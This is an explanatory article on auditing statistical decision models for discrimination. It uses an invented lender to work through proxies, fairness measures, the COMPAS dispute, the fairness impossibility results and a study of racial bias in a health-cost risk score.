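# Auditing decision models for discrimination and harmful feedback loops

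## What is an algorithmic audit, and what can go wrong in a decision model?

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of a decision model, or of the way an organisation uses one, against a stated standard. A decision model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose score or label helps to decide something about a person or a place, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, which patients get extra care, which streets are patrolled, or which benefit claims are investigated. The standard may be a law, a company's own policy or a numerical limit on the gap between two groups. Many audits test whether a model leaves some groups worse off without good reason. Some also test whether the model's decisions have altered the records that people use to check it.

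### From old records to a decision

Calder Credit, an invented lender, makes $10,000 loans in one American city and has files on 40,000 past loans. To build a model, Calder's analysts turn the files into a table, the training set, with one row for each borrower. Most columns hold what Calder knew on the day of the application, such as income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments and ZIP code. The last column is 1 if the borrower repaid the loan and 0 if not.

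The target, that last column, is partly a choice. The analysts could count a loan as unpaid once a payment is 90 days late, or only once Calder writes the loan off. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out that creditworthiness is a concept lenders made up for the purpose of lending, not a trait people simply have or lack. They treat a badly chosen target as especially serious because it is bound to skew the predictions. For example, an employer that trains a model on performance reviews gets a model that predicts managers' opinions. Calder's table also has no rows, and so no outcomes, for the people Calder turned away.

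A learning algorithm then looks for a formula that reproduces the last column from the others as closely as possible. The formula gives each new applicant a score. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, the ideal score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with inputs x who repay. A score of 0.87 means that about 87 in 100 such borrowers repay. The score describes a group of people with similar inputs, and Barocas and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability that a particular person will repay.

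Calder turns scores into decisions with a threshold, which it sets according to what it earns and loses on loans. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $6,000 on a default. A loan to someone with score p then earns 1,000p − 6,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. Calder approves the applicant at 0.87 and refuses one at 0.84. A lender that lost only $4,000 on a default would set its threshold at 0.80 and approve both, using the same model. An audit therefore has to cover how a model is used as well as its formula.

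The formula can also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. If few of the 40,000 rows come from one group, and its members' finances follow a different pattern, the formula will mostly fit everyone else. The overall error rate could be 5 percent while the rate for the smaller group is much higher.

### Why deleting race does not remove its influence

A protected group is defined by a trait, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. A proxy is an input that carries information about such a trait without recording it directly. In a segregated city, ZIP code is a proxy for race.

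Calder's table has no race column. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for loans. Of these, 800 Black applicants and 200 white applicants live in the east of the city, and the rest live in the west. Among past borrowers, 82 percent of those in the east and 90 percent of those in the west repaid. A model with ZIP code as its only input therefore predicts a repayment probability of 0.82 for everyone in the east and 0.90 for everyone in the west. With an approval threshold of 0.86, Calder approves 20 percent of the Black applicants and 80 percent of the white applicants.

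Real models have many inputs, and most are much weaker proxies than this, but their effects add up. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. That is useless alone for guessing someone's sex, but useful in combination with the many other sites in a browsing history. As a rough calculation, suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of n independent, normally distributed inputs. The best guess at a person's group is then right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 54 percent for one input, 84 percent for a hundred and 98 percent for four hundred. So if race helped to predict repayment in the old files, deleting the race column from a table with many other columns changes little, because the learning algorithm arrives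 at nearly the same formula using those columns.

A questionnaire can have the same defect. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) describes the LSI–R, a form that prisoners in many American states fill in so that officials can estimate their risk of reoffending. The form has no question about race, but it includes questions about when the prisoner first dealt with the police and whether friends and relatives have criminal records. Alongside this, O'Neil cites New York Civil Liberties Union figures showing that Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 percent of the city's population but 40.6 percent of the people whom police stopped and frisked. Over 90 percent of those stopped were innocent.

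Many of the proxies matter to the decision, which is a reason not to delete them too. Income, for example, differs by race but also affects whether someone can repay. The table also doesn't show why a proxy is predictive. Eastern borrowers may have fallen behind because a local factory closed, or because Calder used to charge them higher rates. The training data could be identical in both cases, even though Calder caused the pattern in the second.

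### Intended unequal treatment and unequal effect

If a manager at Calder orders a higher threshold for Black applicants, the unequal treatment is intentional. It is also intentional if the manager chooses a seemingly neutral factor such as ZIP code in order to keep Black applicants out. Analysts who include ZIP code only because it improves accuracy don't intend unequal treatment, but the approval rates are still 20 and 80 percent. American law addresses intentional discrimination under the doctrine of disparate treatment and unintentional discrimination under disparate impact.

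Amazon's free same-day delivery is a real case of the second sort. In 2016 an investigation found that, in many US cities, the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share among white residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas on cost and efficiency and that race was not a factor. Barocas and colleagues accept that such a gap does not show intent, and ask instead whether it is justified and whether it does harm. They note that people would not have minded much if Amazon had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit, but the racial gap matters because of the history of segregation behind it. An auditor can measure the gap, but needs a further argument to decide whether it amounts to discrimination.

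### Models that supply their own proof

A feedback loop occurs when a model's decisions change the data or the people that the model later judges. Suppose the eastern applicants whom Calder refuses borrow from more expensive lenders, miss more payments as a result, and apply again a year later with worse credit records. Their new scores are lower, which makes the first refusals look correct even though those refusals helped lower the scores.

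O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, made such loops central to her argument about "weapons of math destruction", meaning opaque, large-scale models that do damage. Her first case is Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, D.C., with excellent reviews from her principal and from parents. In 2011 the school district dismissed Wysocki and 205 other teachers over low scores on its evaluation system. Half of Wysocki's evaluation came from a statistical estimate of how much her pupils' test results had improved, based on only 25 or 30 pupils. Many of them had come from a school where 29 percent of pupils ranked as advanced readers, five times the district average, and where reporters later found suspiciously many erasures on the answer sheets. If someone there had corrected the tests, her pupils started the year with inflated scores and would have seemed to fall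 back in her class. The district called the erasures suggestive but not conclusive, and let the dismissal stand.

O'Neil stresses that the Washington district could not find out whether its dismissals were mistakes, because it never saw how the dismissed teachers would have done. Their absence looked like success. She writes that such models "define their own reality and use it to justify their results." In her sentencing example, the decision instead helps bring about the outcome that the score predicted. A prisoner gets a longer sentence partly because of a high risk score, spends more years among other offenders, comes out with a record that makes work hard to find, and reoffends.

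The book argues from cases and does not measure how often any of this happens. Even its account of the inflated scores in Wysocki's class is only a plausible reconstruction. One link in a chain of the second kind has firmer evidence. Courts assign bail judges almost at random, and some judges are stricter than others, so researchers can compare similar defendants who did and did not stay in jail before trial. Barocas and colleagues report that detention raises the chance of conviction. Checking a bail model against case outcomes would therefore overstate its accuracy.

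Human decision-makers are not fair by default either. The same textbook cites a 2002 study in which automated mortgage underwriting was more accurate and less racially unequal than manual underwriting, and O'Neil grants that risk scores have made sentencing more consistent. Her complaint is narrower than her book's title suggests. She approves of baseball statistics, where anyone can look up the data and analysts use each day's results to correct their predictions. Models like the Washington one lack both safeguards, and an audit is one way to supply them from outside.

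### From paired testers to platform audits

Audits for discrimination are older than decision models. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how community groups and researchers worked together to gather evidence of discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s, before American law protected civil rights. Oh and Yinger (2015) date the first paired tests of housing to the 1950s. In a paired test, two people with matching incomes and family circumstances, for instance one white and one Black, ask about the same flat. If the agent shows it to one and tells the other that it is taken, the tester has evidence against that agent. Repeating the test with many agents gives an estimate of how common discrimination is. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) lists its nationwide studies using this method as 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The second,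 HUD's *Housing Discrimination Study* (1991), consisted of 3,800 audits.

Two live testers always differ in more than race, and they may behave differently if they expect discrimination. In hiring, researchers therefore moved towards correspondence studies, in which they send employers invented résumés that differ only in a cue to race, such as the name. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements with four résumés each and found that applicants with Black-sounding names got fewer callbacks. This method gives researchers more control, but it can only test the stage at which somebody reads résumés. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 such hiring studies, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. Similarly, if loan officers can overrule Calder's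 score, an audit that tests only the score will miss any discrimination in their decisions.

In 2014 Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed to carry the method over to internet platforms, and described five designs:

- In a code audit, the researcher obtains the program and inspects it.
- In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users report or share what the platform showed them.
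- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated queries and stores the answers.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users with chosen traits.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer human testers take the place of those programs.

"Auditing Algorithms" (Sandvig et al., 2014) argues that examining code alone is unlikely to reveal much. No engineer writes the line "if not white, discriminate", and harmful behaviour may appear only when the program meets particular data. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did. User surveys and scraping involve no random assignment, so they can reveal a gap but not its cause. Sock puppets, which are programs that impersonate users, allow a proper experiment but, in the paper's assessment, exposed researchers to prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The paper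 favours the crowdsourced design, which uses human testers, largely because a person using a website is unlikely to break that law.

Sandvig and colleagues also saw that the new audits would change the relationship between auditors and those they audit. A housing study estimated discrimination across many landlords without focusing on any one of them, but a study of a search engine is in practice a study of Google, which can resist being audited.

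### Who audits, and what they examine

The word "audit" has since spread to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define it more narrowly as an independent assessment of a specific, named target against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability. Even under that definition, they found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022.

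A developer's own staff can audit a model, provided they are separate from the team that built it. A company can also hire an outside firm. Regulators audit algorithms during investigations. Australia's competition authority, for example, inspected the ranking algorithm of the hotel site Trivago and found that it favoured hotels that paid higher commissions. Researchers, journalists and campaigners often audit without being asked, as when the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts in 2021 to find out what TikTok would recommend to them. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, describes both cases.

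In ordinary usage, an external audit is one done by someone outside the organisation that builds or uses the model, including a hired firm. Birhane and colleagues instead call any auditor with a contract "internal", because the client usually selects and pays that auditor. An auditor who works uninvited has more freedom but no right of access. How far anyone should trust an audit's result depends partly on who pays for it and who grants access.

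Audits differ as much in what they examine. At Calder the options would look like this:

| Object of the audit | What the auditor does at Calder | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Reads the lending policy and the record of who approved the model | Practice that departs from the policy |
| Data | Checks who is in the 40,000 files and how analysts defined "repaid" | How Calder sets and applies the threshold |
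| Outputs | Compares scores and decisions for real or invented applicants | The reason for a gap |
| Internals | Inspects the code, the formula and its weights | Behaviour that depends on who applies |
| Effects on people | Follows up applicants, including those Calder refused | Which step caused the harm |

The result of an audit can depend on the conditions in which the model is used. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99 percent confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default of 80 percent. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing a model under the conditions of actual use. That seems right for a question about harm, since police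 officers may well leave the default unchanged.

The dispute also shows why an auditor needs an agreed standard. The four UK regulators found few specific rules outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation, and the DRCF concluded that an audit without common standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

An impact assessment overlaps with an audit but is a different exercise. In it, an organisation sets out whom a system might harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do in response, usually before it starts to use the system. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Birhane and colleagues allow for audits before, during and after a launch, so timing alone does not separate the two. An audit and an impact assessment differ in who does the work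 and what that work has to produce. Calder's managers might write in an impact assessment that using ZIP codes could lower approvals in the east of the city, and promise to monitor this. An auditor independent of the people who built the model would calculate the approval rates from its decisions.

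## How does an auditor measure unequal outcomes?

To check whether a lender approved the right people, an auditor needs to know each person's outcome as well as the approval rates. The auditor can then use decisions and outcomes together to calculate several measures of inequality, and a model can do well on some and badly on others.

### One table of counts

Suppose Calder Credit has a cheaper repayment plan for borrowers who have fallen behind, and wants a model to identify those who would catch up on it. Last year Calder gave the plan to all 200 borrowers in arrears, 100 white and 100 Black, so it knows which of them caught up. An auditor runs the new model on their old files and counts the results.

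| | White borrowers | Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Model would offer the plan, borrower caught up | 35 | 21 |
| Model would offer the plan, borrower did not catch up | 15 | 9 |
| Model would refuse the plan, borrower caught up | 15 | 9 |
| Model would refuse the plan, borrower did not catch up | 35 | 61 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. Here it is 50 percent for white borrowers and 30 percent for Black borrowers. The other measures are also fractions of the counts.

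| Measure | Definition | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Offers ÷ everyone in the group | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Offers to people who did not catch up ÷ all who did not catch up | 30% | 13% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Refusals of people who caught up ÷ all who caught up | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Offers to people who caught up ÷ all offers | 70% | 70% |

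The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, here 20 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest selection rate, so for Black borrowers it is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. Calder's model has predictive parity because its PPV is the same in both groups. It lacks error-rate balance, which requires each of the two error rates to be the same in both groups.

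A "positive" is whatever the model is built to detect, whether or not it is good news. For Calder, a positive is a borrower who will catch up, so a false negative denies someone a plan that would have worked. In a model built to detect future offenders, the error that hurts the person is a false positive.

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups, meaning that P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the same in both groups for every score s. The auditor can check this from the counts by treating "offer" and "refuse" as a score with two values. Among borrowers with an offer, 70 percent of each group caught up. Among those refused, 15 of 50 white borrowers (30 percent) caught up, but only 9 of 70 Black borrowers (13 percent) did. The label therefore has predictive parity but is not calibrated.

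### How large a gap in selection rates counts?

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening model passes 50 of the men and 38 of the women. The impact ratio is the women's pass rate divided by the men's, which is 0.76. US agencies have had guidelines for such cases since 1978. Under the four-fifths rule in the version published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group.

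The gap could still be luck. If men and women really had the same chance, the best estimate of that chance would be the pooled rate, 88/200 or 0.44. The test divides the observed gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.7

By convention, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 5 percent of the time. It would produce a gap as large as this one about 9 percent of the time, so this gap is not significant. If ten times as many people applied and the rates stayed the same, the ratio would still be 0.76, but z would be about 5.4 and chance would no longer be a credible explanation.

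A statistically significant gap can still be small, because z grows with the number of applicants. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply, and 50 percent of the men and 49 percent of the women pass, z is about 4.5 even though the ratio of the pass rates is 0.98. A sensible working definition of adverse impact therefore requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap.

The guidelines allow exceptions to this threshold. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from the group. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are small, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same test used elsewhere. Combining different jobs also enlarges the sample, but it can hide a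 gap or create one. The agencies start with the whole hiring process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually take no action over one part of it, such as a screening model.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test of discrimination. They call it crude because it flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones. If 99 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass, the ratio of 0.91 passes the rule, even though women fail ten times as often. If 2 percent of men and 1.5 percent of women pass, the ratio of 0.75 fails it, even though the gap is half a percentage point.

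Raghavan and Kim also worry that using such a ratio as a target when building a model encourages gaming. The employer that passed 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women could advertise to attract 20 more men who had no chance of getting the job. The men's pass rate would fall to 42 percent and the ratio would rise to 0.91, without any benefit to women.

The guidelines may be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when its article was written. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

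### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported that a widely used decision model called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted defendants as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor violations.

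The reporters calculated error rates for 7,214 people with two years of records. They counted medium and high scores, meaning those above 4, as predictions of reoffending because Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, wrote in its user guide that both were of interest to supervision agencies. The percentages below come from the reporters' published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
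|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored above 4 | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people whom the police did not arrest again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high risk, the false positive rates were 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. ProPublica also used a regression to estimate that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants of the same age band, sex, criminal history and later record.

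Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. Equivant, which now markets Northpointe's products, gives the main points in its *Response to ProPublica*. Northpointe argued that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignore the difference in base rates, and that the correct ones showed no bias. Northpointe relied on predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk score was right about equally often for Black and white defendants. It also argued that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this in one sense, because the score correctly ranked two random defendants of the same race about 62 percent of the time, whether they were Black or white.

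ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded an error that affected four of 10,985 people. It also reasonably objected that Northpointe had smoothed its accuracy curves even though the score takes only ten values, which concealed differences between the races. But it misinterpreted the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a higher-risk score raises the odds of reoffending. ProPublica calculated a ratio of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and wrongly concluded that a white defendant with such a score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own table, 59 percent of white defendants with a higher-risk score reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants. The rate was higher for Black defendants despite their smaller ratio because their odds of reoffending were higher before the score was considered.

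Other researchers later found problems on both sides. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the two-year samples, which many other studies had reused. If a sample contains too many reoffenders, base rates and predictive values will be too high. False positive and false negative rates need not change, because each is calculated only among people who had the same outcome.

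Another weakness of ProPublica's regression is that it sorts people into only three age bands. Age strongly affects the score, so an age difference within a band could look like an effect of race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used age in years. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the current charge reduced this ratio to 1.72, which is still substantial. Even this adjustment assumes that each extra year of age has the same effect on the log-odds.

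The same Northpointe score corresponded to different reoffending rates for men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Both sides also had to use arrests as a substitute for crimes, and arrests are a poor substitute if police catch offenders from one group more often.

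### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them and wrongly flags (1 − p)FPR·N. By the definition of PPV, the number of wrong flags divided by the number of right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for FPR gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

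Calder's repayment model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in both groups. The white borrowers' base rate is 0.5, so their false positive rate is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 30 percent. The Black borrowers' base rate is 0.3, so their false positive rate is 3/7 × 3/7 × 0.7, or about 13 percent. With these base rates, the false positive rates could match only if the PPV or the FNR differed between the groups.

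In Broward County, the recidivism rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Because these rates differed, a higher-risk score that was about equally reliable for both groups had to produce at least one error rate that differed between them. ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more often labeled higher risk, and Northpointe was also right that the score meant roughly the same for both races.

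A developer can still choose which measure to let differ between groups. Chouldechova calculated that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28 to around 70 percent for them to have the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants. In at least some cases, Chouldechova would prefer to let the PPV differ, which a developer can do by setting a different threshold for each group.

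*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores, without any threshold. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration, meaning that each score matches the rate of the outcome in each group, so 60 percent of the people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who do not have it. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

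Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members with the outcome, and y the average score of its members without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting the conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

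Both results take the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers decisions to which people can adapt, as when taxpayers decide whether to file honestly. In its model, a person complies if r(TPR − FPR) is at least c, where r is the value of a favourable decision and c is the person's cost of complying. TPR is the true positive rate, 1 − FNR, so TPR − FPR is how much complying improves the chance of a favourable decision. An agency can first equalise the error rates by adding randomness to its decisions, then set r separately for each group so that both groups comply equally often. This makes the base rates equal, so error-rate balance and predictive parity both hold.

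The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50 percent of group X and 16 percent of group Y comply without any incentive, because complying costs Y more. To bring Y up to 50 percent, the agency attaches a reward to the favourable decision for Y but not for X. Unequal rewards are unavoidable when one group's costs are uniformly higher. If the costs differ less uniformly, the same reward can sometimes equalize compliance, as in another example where it brings both groups to 84 percent.

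The earlier theorems still hold wherever base rates differ. This approach also does not help with things that people can no longer change, so a bail court could not use it to equalise the number of earlier convictions. A tax office, however, might use it to influence next year's returns.

### Choosing a measure by the harm at stake

A model usually cannot satisfy every measure, so an auditor has to ask which inequality causes the harm. Chouldechova analyzed a simple sentencing rule that gives the maximum sentence to defendants labeled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Under this rule, among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the average sentences of Black and white defendants equals the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum were one year longer than the minimum and the error rates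 were those of Broward County, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not. The false positive rate is an obvious measure to compare when a false positive takes away someone's liberty.

It is less suitable when the label brings help. American federal courts have a risk score meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score can bring a benefit, and a false negative means that someone who needed support did not get it. Calder's repayment plan also offers help, and its false negative rate is 30 percent in both groups. An auditor who looked only at the impact ratio of 0.60 would miss that borrowers who could benefit from the plan had the same chance of getting it in either group.

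Selection rates are a more suitable measure for decisions about jobs or university places, where law or policy may call for selecting similar proportions of each group. Chouldechova finds equal selection rates difficult to justify for predictions of crime. Calibration matters most when an official sees the score and makes the final decision. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means a different risk for each group, the official has a clear incentive to treat the groups differently. A score with several uses may need several measures. For example, if a score helps decide both who stays in jail and who gets drug treatment, false positives could do harm in the jail decision and false negatives in the treatment decision.

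### When groups differ in their spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to using error rates as a test of fairness. Imagine that a court knows each defendant's risk exactly and detains everyone whose risk is 25 percent or more. In group A, 80 people have a 10 percent risk and 20 have a 40 percent risk. Group B has 50 of each. The court therefore detains 20 people in group A and 50 in group B. It detains 12 of the 84 people in group A who would not have reoffended, and 30 of the 75 in group B. The false positive rates are 14 and 40 percent, even though the court treats people with the same risk the same way.

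Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people close to the threshold. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it also reflects how risk is distributed within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

To see what equal false positive rates would require, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each Broward defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence. In the data, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were later arrested for one. If 25 percent were the best threshold for everyone, the best way to equalise the false positive rates would be to use a threshold of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. The 2018 text assigns 17 percent to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because it goes on to argue that white defendants would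 face the stricter standard. The court would then detain some white defendants who posed less risk than Black defendants it released. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that releasing those higher-risk defendants could hurt Black communities too, because victims of violence often know their attackers.

They also show that a false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. The risk estimates ranked defendants about equally well within each race. Adding noise to Black defendants' scores until the scores were barely better than guesses would have equalised the false positive rates. The false positive rate for Black defendants would also fall if police began arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences and courts released them because they posed little risk of violence. The group would then include more people whom courts correctly release, although the policy would have made Black people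 worse off.

Calibration has weaknesses too. Calder's original loan model used only ZIP code. If Black and white borrowers within each part of the city repay at the same rate, its scores are perfectly calibrated. But it still refuses everyone in the mostly Black east, including people whose income and credit history would have qualified them. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of model to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. They recommend that lenders estimate risk from all the relevant information and apply one threshold to everyone.

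Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that designers should compare the consequences of different policies instead of using formal definitions of fairness as design rules. In one example, a college values both academic preparation and a diverse student body. They prove that imposing any of several common fairness definitions almost always leaves the college with less of both than it could have had. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, sought to write one formal definition into law by requiring equal error rates across groups in pretrial risk assessments.

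The critique is a convincing argument against forcing error rates to be equal, but a weaker one against measuring them. A defendant who would not have reoffended but spends months in jail suffers the same harm whether or not the threshold was fair, and the false positive rate shows how often that happens in each group. The case for a single threshold also depends on the assumptions that a mistake does about the same harm whoever it affects and that the risk estimates are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge both assumptions, and accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in base rates.

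An auditor can partly distinguish an unfair standard from a difference in risk by looking at people near the threshold. If Calder holds everyone to the same standard, the Black and white borrowers it barely approves should repay at about the same rate. If the Black borrowers repay noticeably more often, Calder probably held them to a higher standard. But the ZIP-code model would pass this test, so the auditor must also check what information the score leaves out.

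## Can the auditor trust the outcome data?

Error rates, predictive value and calibration all compare a model's output with recorded outcomes. Those records often measure the wrong thing and leave some people out, and either fault can make an unfair model look fair. A hospital's files, for example, may show what a patient's care cost more reliably than how ill the patient was. And if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have come back for trial.

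### A health model that predicted spending

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. The programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so places are scarce, and hospitals and insurers use risk scores to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used of these tools.

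The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that already used the model, and had no contact with its manufacturer until they had finished. The hospital's records gave them the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the insurance claims that the model used as inputs, and knew what the manufacturer had trained it to predict. They could link each score to the patient's diagnoses, blood tests and later costs. Few outside auditors get this much data. With only the scores and health records, the researchers could have found a racial gap but would have had to guess at its cause.

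The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse test results than white patients with the same score, including systolic blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher and more severe diabetes.

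The cause was the model's label (the outcome it learned to predict), which was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The model did not use race as an input.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

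An auditor who checked the model's calibration against cost, the outcome the manufacturer used, would have passed it, because Black and white patients with equal scores cost about the same. The model fails only when the auditor checks it against illness instead.

Both results can hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but cost more in emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices, but they cannot tell from their data how much each contributes. Whatever the reason, a model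 that predicts cost accurately will give a Black patient the same score as a healthier white patient.

People often quote the study's simulation-based estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used the patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance, so the estimate is more useful for measuring the size of the problem than for predicting what a fix would achieve.

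To test a repair, they trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and checked them on the rest. Only the label differed.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
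| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. Which matters more depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since saving money is one of the programme's aims. Neither label measures how much a patient would benefit from a nurse's attention. The hospital assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most.

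Doctors could correct the scores, but corrected them only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of enrolled patients, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised their share to 26.9 percent.

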